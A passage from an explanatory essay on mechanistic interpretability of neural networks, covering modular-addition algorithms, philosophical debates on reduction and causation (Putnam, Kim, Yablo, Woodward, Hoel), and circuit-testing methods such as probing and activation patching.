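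However, a few weights have a very large effect on behaviour. In 2024, Yu and colleagues identified "super weights", single parameters whose removal makes a language model far worse at predicting text. Subramanian and colleagues set the published super weights to zero in five models and measured perplexity, a score that rises as predictions get worse. In OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so the damage looks much smaller if "behaviour" means choosing among fixed answers.

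Subramanian and colleagues also tested five models without published super weights. Zeroing the largest weights in these models had no measurable effect, which they take as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal. But the test doesn't show that these models lack super weights, because they chose the weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues had looked for unusually large activations and traced them back to particular weights.

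A weight that is disastrous to remove is not necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked weights in a smaller OLMo model, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 26%, roughly chance. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

### The clock and the pizza

The two XOR networks gave the same answers by different procedures, but we designed both by hand. The best-known evidence that training can also produce such pairs comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this addition with numbers that wrap around at 59. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, combine ordinary layers with attention, which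 controls how much each position in the input draws on the others.

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. Write p for the number at which the sums wrap around:

1. Represent each number a as a point on a circle, (cos θa, sin θa), where θa = 2πka/p and k is a whole number, the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, this is an ordinary clock face, with 30° between neighbouring hours.
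2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates. For example, cos(θa + θb) = cos θa·cos θb − sin θa·sin θb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(θa + θb − θc), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock.

The second step multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this, but ReLU layers are less suited to it. The pizza algorithm uses averages and absolute values instead:

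1. Place the numbers on a circle as before.
2. Find the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre.
3. Double the angle of that line, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as in the second XOR network.
4. Give each possible answer c the score |cos((θa − θb)/2)|·cos(θa + θb − θc).

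The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, or one o'clock again. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15°, but it is almost four times as far from the centre, so the correct answer gets a higher score. The method fails for opposite pairs because their midpoints are all at the centre. For example, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 11 and 5, although the sums are 2 and 4. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so pairs nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

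Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. Both got every sum right. In the pizza algorithm, the same small shift to either input's point has the same effect on the scores, because the algorithm uses only the average of the two points. On a measure of this symmetry, where 100% is perfect, the constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the standard one 33.4%. The correct answer's score also depended strongly on the difference between a and b in the constant-attention network, as the pizza formula predicts, but much less in the standard one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

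"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports results for networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased from one network to the next, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so these two algorithms may not be the only ones.

The test based on the difference between a and b uses only the networks' output scores. The two networks therefore behave alike if behaviour means the answer they choose, but not if it includes the scores.

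### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single method rather than different algorithms, and compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the trained networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of values that are close together on its circle, and adding up the scores across frequencies picks out the value that the groups have in common. On this view, the clock and the pizza carry out the same search but store their data differently.

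In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, some of the same researchers make the stronger claim that trained networks don't use the clock algorithm at all (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the two original networks, grouped the hidden units by frequency and plotted the units' totals before the ReLU. The clock algorithm should put these points on a circle and the pizza algorithm should spread them over a disc, but both networks produced a disc. Tests on hundreds of newly trained networks also gave similar shapes for the two architectures.

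This is strong evidence against a pure clock, but the two kinds of network still differ. The appendix to the same study reports a "very strong difference" between them on Zhong and colleagues' symmetry measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few units in the standard transformer have a term that depends directly on a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak non-linear layer. The standard network may therefore use mostly the pizza algorithm and, to a small extent, the clock algorithm.

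Recent papers still use the older descriptions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats the clock as the known mechanism in the standard network, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, presents the clock and the pizza as two algorithms while noting the later unification. Part of the disagreement is about how detailed the description of an algorithm should be. But whether the standard transformer's points form a circle or a disc is a question about the network itself, and the disc counts against describing that network simply as a clock.

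### One algorithm, many circuits

Two networks may use the same algorithm but divide the work differently among their units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks without attention on addition that wraps around at 31. Standard training spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. Adjusting training so that every unit received an equally strong learning signal raised that number to about 254. Both versions represented numbers as angles and added the angles. Accuracy on new sums was 99.8% with standard training and 97.6% with the adjusted training.

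Networks whose circuit used more units were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted units at random, while those with the more concentrated circuit adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. Both differences would have been hard to predict from the networks' outputs before these changes.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers from different random starting points to predict a sequence of four symbols. Their weights were almost completely dissimilar, but this alone is weak evidence that the networks differ, since shuffling the hidden units could also make identical networks look dissimilar. In each network, three directions out of 64 in the hidden activations were enough to do the task, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These directions were nearly perpendicular across networks, but the information they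 carried was almost perfectly correlated.

Three more of Schiffman's networks used rotations for modular addition, but with different sets of frequencies, so an explanation in terms of rotations covers all three while one that names the frequencies covers only one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for whatever stays the same across random starting points, because an explanation can hold at a higher level even when the components differ.

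Behaviour can still help to identify an algorithm. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that success at a task doesn't show how a network does it, but argue that unusual inputs and patterns of error can narrow down the possibilities. The pizza algorithm's low scores for nearly opposite pairs are one such pattern, though a researcher who recorded only the networks' final answers would have missed it because those answers were all correct.

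## If the parameters settle the output, what is left to explain?

With a complete base, anyone can calculate a network's output, but they may still have no idea why the network gave it. Philosophers have argued about the same gap between calculation and explanation in physics. Hilary Putnam made the case for it in 1973 with the example of a peg and a board.

### The peg and the board

The board has two holes, a circle one inch across and a square with one-inch sides. In the version in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999), the peg is a cube with 15/16-inch sides. It goes through the square hole because 15/16 is less than 1. It doesn't go through the round hole because the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, and the wood is too rigid to deform enough to let it through.

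In principle, a physicist could deduce the same result from the state of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam accepted this but denied that the deduction would explain anything. He argued that an explanation has to bring out the relevant features, and this deduction obscures the peg's shape with detail about particles. Lugg replies in *Putnam on reductionism* that someone could keep the link between deducing and explaining but drop the demand that explanations be revealing. The deduction would then still be an explanation, though an unrevealing one.

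Sober agrees that giving too much detail is a smaller fault than citing something irrelevant. Saying that the peg fits the square hole because it is green would be a mistake, since its colour makes no difference to whether it fits. The particle explanation contains no such mistake, only more detail than most people want.

Both sides accept that the particles determine the shape. Sober distinguishes two claims that are both called reductionism. The first is that lower-level properties determine the higher-level properties at the same moment. The second is that lower-level properties also explain whatever later events the higher-level ones explain. Putnam grants the first claim and argues only against the second.

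The details can also earn their place. Suppose cigarettes contain one of two cancer-causing ingredients, A1 or A2, half of them each. To put invented numbers on Sober's example, let A1 give a smoker a 30% chance of lung cancer and A2 a 10% chance. The chance from smoking as such is then the weighted average:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

"He smoked" explains the illness, but "he inhaled A1" gives a more accurate probability and identifies the substance a chemist should remove. Similarly, explaining why some of Sager and colleagues' modular-addition networks survived damage better than others required a lower-level fact, namely how widely each network distributed its computation across its units.

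Sober seems right about single events. A full trace of one forward pass explains its output, though in tedious detail. But most questions about networks are general, such as why a network correctly answers sums that were not in its training data. A trace for every possible input would be a very long table, and someone might read all of it without learning why the network gets those sums right.

### In search of the Donkey Kong transistor

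Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much a researcher can learn from complete data. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and (in a nearly identical version) an early Atari games console, because people already understood it and the answers could be checked. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and built a simulation that gave the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording then studied the chip as a neuroscientist would study an animal, treating the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its three behaviours.

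"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a lesion study that damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, so that it stayed switched on. The study counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

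(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, and presumably some games use a particular part while starting up and others don't. Damaging certain transistors among the 186 does stop Donkey Kong, but that doesn't show that their job is to run the game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might make that inference and announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor.

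Other standard methods from neuroscience were also misleading. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel, and a few switched on much more often at certain brightnesses. None of the five transistors they display is directly related to pixel brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.

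They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, where results build up. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that compresses all the transistors' activity into six patterns did better. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

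Electrical engineers explain the chip differently. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes a register or sends something out. One of its modules does arithmetic. That module contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. At every level, an engineer can say how the outputs depend on the inputs, and could often build the same module in another way.

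Jonas and Kording arguably set their methods an unfairly hard test, since they simulated only ten seconds of each game and couldn't play any of them. They concede much of this. They write that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled which instruction the chip was executing, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that such chips contain them. People who study neural networks have more control, because they can choose any input they like, but they know less about which parts to look for. The 6502 has a satisfying explanation because a small team designed the chip from one, whereas nobody planned the parts of a trained network.

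### The recipe and the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network and how it learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. People can read the code, teach it and adapt it to new problems. They can also inspect every weight and activation, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by citing those numbers.

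Their argument depends on how far a task can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No one has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, because any short list leaves out rules that matter a great deal. Recognising everyday objects is even harder to compress, because so much of what people know about them is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. No principle generates those facts, so a network that has learned them has to store them.

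In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording thought that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, couldn't readily be reduced below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which may have been too pessimistic. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) mentions a method that trains only a fraction of a network's weights with no loss in performance, and a study that predicted as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. It suggests that shorter descriptions may still be found. But 5% of a few million weights is still far too many for anyone to take in, and Lillicrap and Kording would reasonably say that a smaller set of numbers is not yet an explanation.

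Explanations from training work in some cases. Ku and colleagues explain why GPT-4 counted 30 letters better than 29 by referring only to the text it learned from. But it is often impossible to tell from the training code what a network has learned. Schiffman's three modular-addition networks came from the same training procedure but ended up with different sets of frequencies, and the code doesn't show which network has which. For a large model, the code is even less informative without the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording think nobody can summarise.

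They say they would change their minds if shown a useful description of a trained network, meaning one that would let a programmer write code that builds an equally good network without training. By that standard, modular addition looks like a success, because the pizza algorithm is specific enough that someone could work out the weights by hand. Nothing comparable exists for recognising cats. An earlier paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), recommended using artificial networks to settle what "understanding" means, because researchers can know the wiring, the learning rule and every training example.

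### Explanation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording, and their reason also involves compression. They argue that a network that does well on new examples must have learned some of the world's regularities in training, and that these must be somewhere in its internal structure. They call this the Explanatory View, the idea that a network that generalises already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour and that the researcher's job is to extract it.

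Compression here means a shorter description from which one can recover the observations. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's position at a thousand moments. On this view, an explanation is a compression that also helps a person understand. A zip file does not qualify, because it is shorter than the document inside it but does not help anyone understand that document.

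The Explanatory View lets us distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. A description is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, the second XOR network computes |x1 − x2|, but it could be described as "count the inputs that are on, then subtract two if both are". This description is behaviourally faithful because it gets all four outputs right. It is not explanatorily faithful, because for the input (1, 1) its intermediate count is 2, while the network's hidden activations are both 0.

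Rescaling a hidden unit changes its activations without changing what the unit contributes, so "match" has to be defined with care. The definition also requires activations to match closely, which leaves open how closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. The explanation "it adds angles" is precise enough to predict a modular-addition network's answers, but predicting its scores, or guaranteeing that it never makes a mistake, requires more precision.

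They accept that the best explanation depends on the person as well as the network, because people start with different concepts and want to do different things with the answer. This is compatible with the idea that the explanation is already in the network. The internal steps are the same whoever looks at them, but people can still disagree about which summary of those steps is most useful.

#### Would people understand it?

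People may not be able to understand the structure in a network. A model might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand most (in the weak form) or all (in the strong form) of what is important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences. They acknowledge that they give no arguments for the principle, and they say the whole field is in trouble unless at least the weak form is true.

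The modular-addition networks are probably the best evidence in its favour. Training produced methods that nobody had programmed in, and people could write them down as formulas. There is also some evidence from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and showed grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then solved more positions of the same kind than they had before. Only four grandmasters took part, but they were able to learn concepts that were apparently new to them.

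It would be rash to conclude much from either case. Modular addition is a mathematical task with a short solution, and people understood clock faces long before they looked inside a transformer. The chess positions came from a process that was looking for concepts people could learn, so it could hardly have turned up the ones they can't. The balloons are a problem too. A model may have absorbed millions of facts that follow from no principle, and then there is no short description to find, alien or otherwise. (Whether size alone defeats circuit explanations is a separate argument.)

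Another difficulty with the strong form is that it allows humans unlimited time, memory aids and other tools. With enough time and paper, a person could follow every multiplication in a forward pass. If that counted as understanding, the principle would be trivially true and nobody would need interpretability research. The principle therefore has to mean that a person could grasp a compressed account, and someone has to define how compressed it must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definitions for later work. Without those definitions, it is hard to say what would refute the principle, because a failed search for an explanation might always mean that nobody had searched for long enough.

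### Kim's exclusion argument

Researchers who find a feature they understand will probably want to say that it causes the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include a causal requirement in their test for a representation. The activations must carry information about some property, the model must use that information, and a researcher must be able to make the model treat one input as another by inserting the wrong activations. But if the exact activations already suffice for the output, it is hard to see what the feature contributes causally.

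Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reductionism and Causal Structures*, describe how natural this worry is. Suppose neurons A and B fire, and someone finds out what made each of them fire. There then seems to be no room for a further cause of A and B firing together.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned the worry into an argument against the idea that mental states cause bodily movements without being physical states. We can apply it to the original XOR network by adding an extra unit that outputs "yes" whenever h1 − h2 is greater than ½. On the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1, so the difference is 1 and the unit outputs "yes". We will call the exact state (2, 1) P and the feature "the difference is greater than ½" M. On the four inputs in the table, M is present exactly when at least one input is on.

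1. Supervenience: M cannot change unless the exact activations change, and P guarantees M.
2. Distinctness: M is not the same property as P, because the state (1, 0) also has M.
3. Efficacy: M causes the "yes".
4. Closure: if a physical event has a cause at some time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. Here the cause is P, given the weights that follow it.
5. Exclusion: no event has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is a case of overdetermination.
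6. No overdetermination: the "yes" is not like the death of a man hit by two bullets, either of which would have killed him.

By closure, P is sufficient for the "yes". M is distinct from P, and the two are not independent causes of the "yes", so M can't also be a sufficient cause, which contradicts the third premise. Keeping M as a cause requires rejecting one of the other premises. Kim advised rejecting distinctness where possible, by reducing the higher-level property to its physical base.

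The closure premise is easy to accept for a network, for the same reason that strong emergence in its output is implausible. Most replies begin with the exclusion premise.

Little of this applies to circuits. The weights determine the output only when combined with an input, and the input affects the output through h1 and h2. So h2 is still a cause of the output, just as a middle domino is still a cause of the last one's fall. A circuit's parts don't exclude it as a cause either. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers generally think parts make up a mechanism rather than cause it. The exclusion argument does threaten features like M, which exist at the same time as the activations that realise them and could have been realised by other activations.

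Grasso and colleagues reply that the worry confuses causing with predicting. They imagine frogs that eat small bugs coming from the left or the right and flee from a large "super-bug", which looks like a left-bug joined to a right-bug. One species has three central neurons, including one that fires only for super-bugs. Another has two, and detects a super-bug when both fire at once. If only single neurons can have causes, the super-bug causes a neuron to fire in the first species, but in the second, two half-bugs cause two separate firings. Yet both species detect super-bugs and jump over them. The neuron-by-neuron account also does not distinguish the two-neuron frog from a pair of simpler one-neuron frogs that sit side by side and leap apart by luck.

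The example shows that predicting what each neuron does doesn't settle what to count as a detector. It may not defeat Kim, though, because a reductionist could answer that a complete description of the neurons includes their connections, and that the two-neuron frog differs from the pair of lucky frogs in those connections.

#### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply uses the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's scarlet colour is sufficient for the pecking, but few people would conclude that its redness had no effect. Redness is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yablo's principle is that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include everything the effect required and nothing else.

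In the network, P is sufficient for the "yes" but includes more than is needed, since (1, 0) would have given the same output as (2, 1). M includes just enough, because the network outputs "yes" in every state with M and in no state without it. "The difference is exactly 1" would be too specific, because the output would still be "yes" if an intervention made the difference 0.8. Yablo adds that red and scarlet aren't rival causes in the way that two bullets are, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Likewise, being in the state (2, 1) is one way of having M.

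Which cause is proportional depends on the effect being explained. If the effect is the exact value of h1 − h2, "greater than ½" is not specific enough. Similarly, in Sober's cigarette example, smoking may be proportional to lung cancer while a particular ingredient is proportional to a particular kind of tumour.

Kim could therefore accept everything in Yablo's story but reply that proportionality concerns a different question, namely which description of a cause is most helpful, and that the scarlet in front of the pigeon still made it peck. This reply is reasonable, but it gives the exclusion premise little support, because if "red" and "scarlet" describe one cause, there is no second cause to exclude.

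#### Woodward's interventions

James Woodward, whose theory of causation underlies most intervention experiments on networks, considers what happens when someone changes the feature. If we set h1 and h2 so that their difference is greater than ½, the output is "yes", whether we use (1, 0), (2, 1) or (5, 4). If we set them so that the difference is ½ or less, the output changes. For Woodward, "M causes the output" means that a reliable pattern of this kind holds.

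Some higher-level quantities fail this test. Take the total hidden activation, h1 + h2, and its effect on the XOR output, y = h1 − 2·h2. Setting the total to 1 with (h1, h2) = (1, 0) gives y = 1, but setting it to 1 with (0, 1) gives y = −2, so making the total 1 has no single effect on y. Woodward gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines a kind that harms the heart with a kind that may protect it, so raising the total could do either. This reply therefore doesn't imply that every quantity someone defines has causal powers.

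Treating a higher-level feature M as a cause requires a change to Woodward's usual rule of holding everything else fixed, because nobody can change M while the activations P that realise it stay fixed. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that, under the rule as written, higher-level features never cause anything. Woodward answers that the rule makes sense only for quantities that can vary separately. An intervention on M has to change P too, and M's failure under the original rule is no evidence against it, because no higher-level feature could pass that test.

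Baumgartner is right that no experiment could separate the effect of M from the effect of the activations. Sober found a similar problem with the peg. Suppose we ask whether the peg would still have gone through if its dimensions had been different but all its particles had stayed exactly as they were. That supposition is impossible, so on the standard logic of counterfactuals, "it would still have gone through" and "it wouldn't have gone through" are both true, and the question supports neither side.

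Kim's deeper objection was that a cause must produce its effect, and knowing that an output depends on M doesn't establish that M produced it. On this view, only the exact activations produce the output.

But if that is the standard, it is hard to stop at activations. A weight on a real chip is a pattern of charge in a memory cell, which is an arrangement of particles. In 2003 Ned Block asked whether Kim's argument implies that all causal powers drain away to the lowest level of physics, if there is one. If so, the weights would have no causal powers either, and "the parameters cause the output" would be as false as "the feature causes the output".

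Kim responded by appealing to identity. A large object's property of having certain parts in a certain arrangement can have causal powers that no single part has, and it doesn't compete with the arranged parts because it is the same thing. On this view the weights keep their causal powers, and so do circuits, since a circuit is just certain weights and activations in a certain arrangement. The argument is harder to apply to M because so many different states realise it. Kim could identify M case by case, so that it is the state (2, 1) on one input and (1, 0) on another. But then two "yes" outputs on different inputs have different causes, and what the two cases have in common plays no causal role, even though that is what a researcher who labels a feature was trying to name.

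### Does grouping states add causal information?

Yablo and Woodward aim to show that higher-level causes are legitimate. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi went further. They argued that a higher-level description can contain more causal information than the lower-level one, and proposed a way to measure that information.

The measure is effective information. Imagine a system with n states, and an experimenter who puts it into one of them at random, each with probability 1/n, and observes which state comes next. Effective information is how much, on average, knowing the starting state tells the experimenter about the next one. In bits,

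EI = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij · log2(p_ij / q_j)

where p_ij is the probability that state i leads to state j, and q_j is how often j comes next when the experimenter averages over all the starting states. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When p_ij is 0, the term counts as 0.

Suppose a system has four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. The system is deterministic, so every transition probability p_ij is 0 or 1. If all four starting states are equally likely, the next state is 1 three-quarters of the time and 4 one-quarter of the time.

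| Start | Next | p / q | log2(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / 0.75 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 / 0.75 | 0.415 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 / 0.75 | 0.415 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 / 0.25 | 2 |

The average of the last column is 0.811 bits.

States 1, 2 and 3 can be combined into group A, with state 4 alone in group B. A leads to A and B leads to B. The experimenter now picks each group with probability ½, so each also comes next half the time. Both rows give log2(1 / 0.5) = 1, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.189 bits more than before, even though the grouped description no longer distinguishes states 1, 2 and 3. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence. It isn't strong emergence, because the grouped description follows from the original one.

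The unit h2 in the XOR network has the same pattern. Three of the four inputs give h2 = 0 and one gives h2 = 1, so the four inputs taken separately carry 0.811 bits about h2. They carry 1 bit when grouped as "both on" and "not both on".

The four-state description does badly here because it distinguishes between states that lead to the same next state. Four equally likely states could carry up to 2 bits, but these carry 0.811, about 41% of the maximum. The two groups carry 1 bit, which is their maximum. In systems with some randomness, grouping can also raise the figure by averaging out noise.

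#### Where the extra bits come from

The obvious objection is that the experimenter has also changed the probabilities. Group A comes up three-quarters of the time when the four states are equally likely, but half the time when the two groups are equally likely. If we keep the original probabilities and only change the labels, the grouped figure is also 0.811 bits. If we instead give states 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/6 each and state 4 a probability of ½, the ungrouped figure rises to 1 bit. Either way the gain disappears, so it seems to have come from the change in probabilities rather than from the higher level.

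The result also depends on how finely we divide the states. Suppose we split state 4 into 4a and 4b, which both lead to 4a. The experimenter now picks one of five states, three-fifths of the time the next state is 1, and the figure is 0.971 bits. Most of the supposed emergence disappears, even though the system's behaviour hasn't changed in any way that matters.

Hoel defends equal chances by comparison with a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign treatments evenly so that the result reflects the treatment and not how often people take it. In a 2017 paper he also compared a system to a communication channel. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under the best choice of inputs, and for the four states it is 1 bit. Grouping the states is then like finding a better code for the channel. This comparison explains well why the grouped description is useful, but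 it also means that the four states could carry 1 bit before they were grouped.

Eberhardt and Lee raised another difficulty in 2022. Some of the groupings Hoel's method allows are ambiguous in the way total cholesterol is. To intervene on a group, the experimenter has to choose a state inside it, and those states may have different effects. The four-state example avoids this because states 1, 2 and 3 all have the same effect.

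Treating all inputs or activation patterns as equally likely is particularly hard to defend for a neural network. Most random token sequences are gibberish, and most combinations of activations never occur in normal use, so the resulting figure would not describe the network as people use it. The figure could instead be based on the inputs users actually send, but it would then depend on the users.

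In 2025 Hoel published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*. The original theory picked out the one level with the highest effective information. The revision treats a system's levels as slices of a single larger object and calculates what each contributes to the system's causal workings that the others don't. Under the revision, a system is emergently complex if these contributions are spread over many levels. Hoel's example is a computer, which we can describe by its circuitry, its machine code or its operating system.

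The new theory builds on how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect, two ideas close to Yablo's. In the four-state example, state 1 is fully sufficient for state 1 to come next, but it isn't very necessary, because states 2 and 3 also lead to state 1. If necessity is one minus the chance of getting the same effect from the other states, and the other three are equally likely, state 1 has a necessity of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Group A has a necessity of 1, because the only alternative is B, which never leads to A.

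This gives a clearer reason to prefer the groups than the original comparison of bits did, and earlier work suggests that the preference doesn't depend on one formula. In 2022, Comolatti and Hoel tried more than a dozen measures of causation and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. But the score of 1/3 still depends on how likely we take the alternatives to be. If state 4 were by far the most likely alternative, state 1 would score as almost fully necessary, and grouping could improve the score only slightly.

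Kim could accept these numbers without giving up the exclusion premise, because the transitions between the four states determine all of them. Applying the theory to a network also requires choosing which groupings to compare. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975. A layer of only 100 on-or-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ states and far more possible groupings.

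## How is a circuit explanation tested, and what does each test show?

Even if features and circuits can cause outputs, as Yablo and Woodward argue, researchers need experiments to show that a particular circuit causes a particular behaviour. They usually choose a behaviour and a set of inputs, locate the components that affect the behaviour, isolate those components from the rest of the network, and then say what each one does.

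The steps support different claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses, a component's relevance from its role, and the roles of single components from the way they fit together. The table below follows these distinctions and adds sufficiency, which circuit researchers also test.

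| Claim | Usual test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain some information (decodability) | Train a small model to read it from them | Whether the network uses it |
| The behaviour depends on a component (necessity) | Ablate the component | What the component does |
| A circuit can produce the behaviour alone (sufficiency) | Ablate everything else | Whether other parts can also produce it |
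| A component does a particular job (causal role) | Change one quantity and check specific predictions | How the components depend on one another |
| The components fit together in a particular way (organisation) | Intervene on several components or paths and compare the results | Whether the same holds for other inputs |

The claims get stronger down the table, but only roughly, since necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other.

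### Reading information and changing it

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. For example, we could add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), to the original XOR network and give it an outgoing weight of 0. In the original network, no probe could predict x1 perfectly from the hidden units, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) gave the same hidden values. With h3 added, a probe can do so, even though h3 has no effect on the output.

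Trained networks also contain information they don't need. Hu and colleagues cite one finding that models encode linguistic properties irrelevant to the task they learned, and another that a probe's accuracy in detecting information doesn't necessarily reflect how much that information matters to behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what researchers can conclude from the presence of information.

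Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. A researcher records an activation on one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and sees whether the output changes. On the input (1, 1), the original XOR network has h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0. On (1, 0) it has h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. We can run the network on (1, 1) and patch in values from (1, 0):

Patch h1 only: y = 1 − 2·1 = −1

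Patch h2 only: y = 2 − 2·0 = 2

Patch both: y = 1 − 2·0 = 1

Each unit affects the output, and together they carry the whole difference between the two inputs. The result depends on which inputs we pair. Patching between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have changed nothing, because the hidden values are the same for both. With language models, researchers therefore write pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in the respect they want to study.

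### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure can find it by listing the names, dropping any that appear twice, and outputting the one that remains.

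Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and items. They measured behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's pre-softmax score (logit) for the right name minus its logit for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. At temperature 1, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar the same but meant no name was the right answer.

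Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit among the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. Each head copies information from some positions in the text to others. To find the important heads, they used path patching, a version of activation patching that inserts the changed activation only along chosen paths through the network. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

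Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching three late heads sharply reduced the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads attended mostly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for earlier heads that control where these three attend, and for the heads that feed those. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

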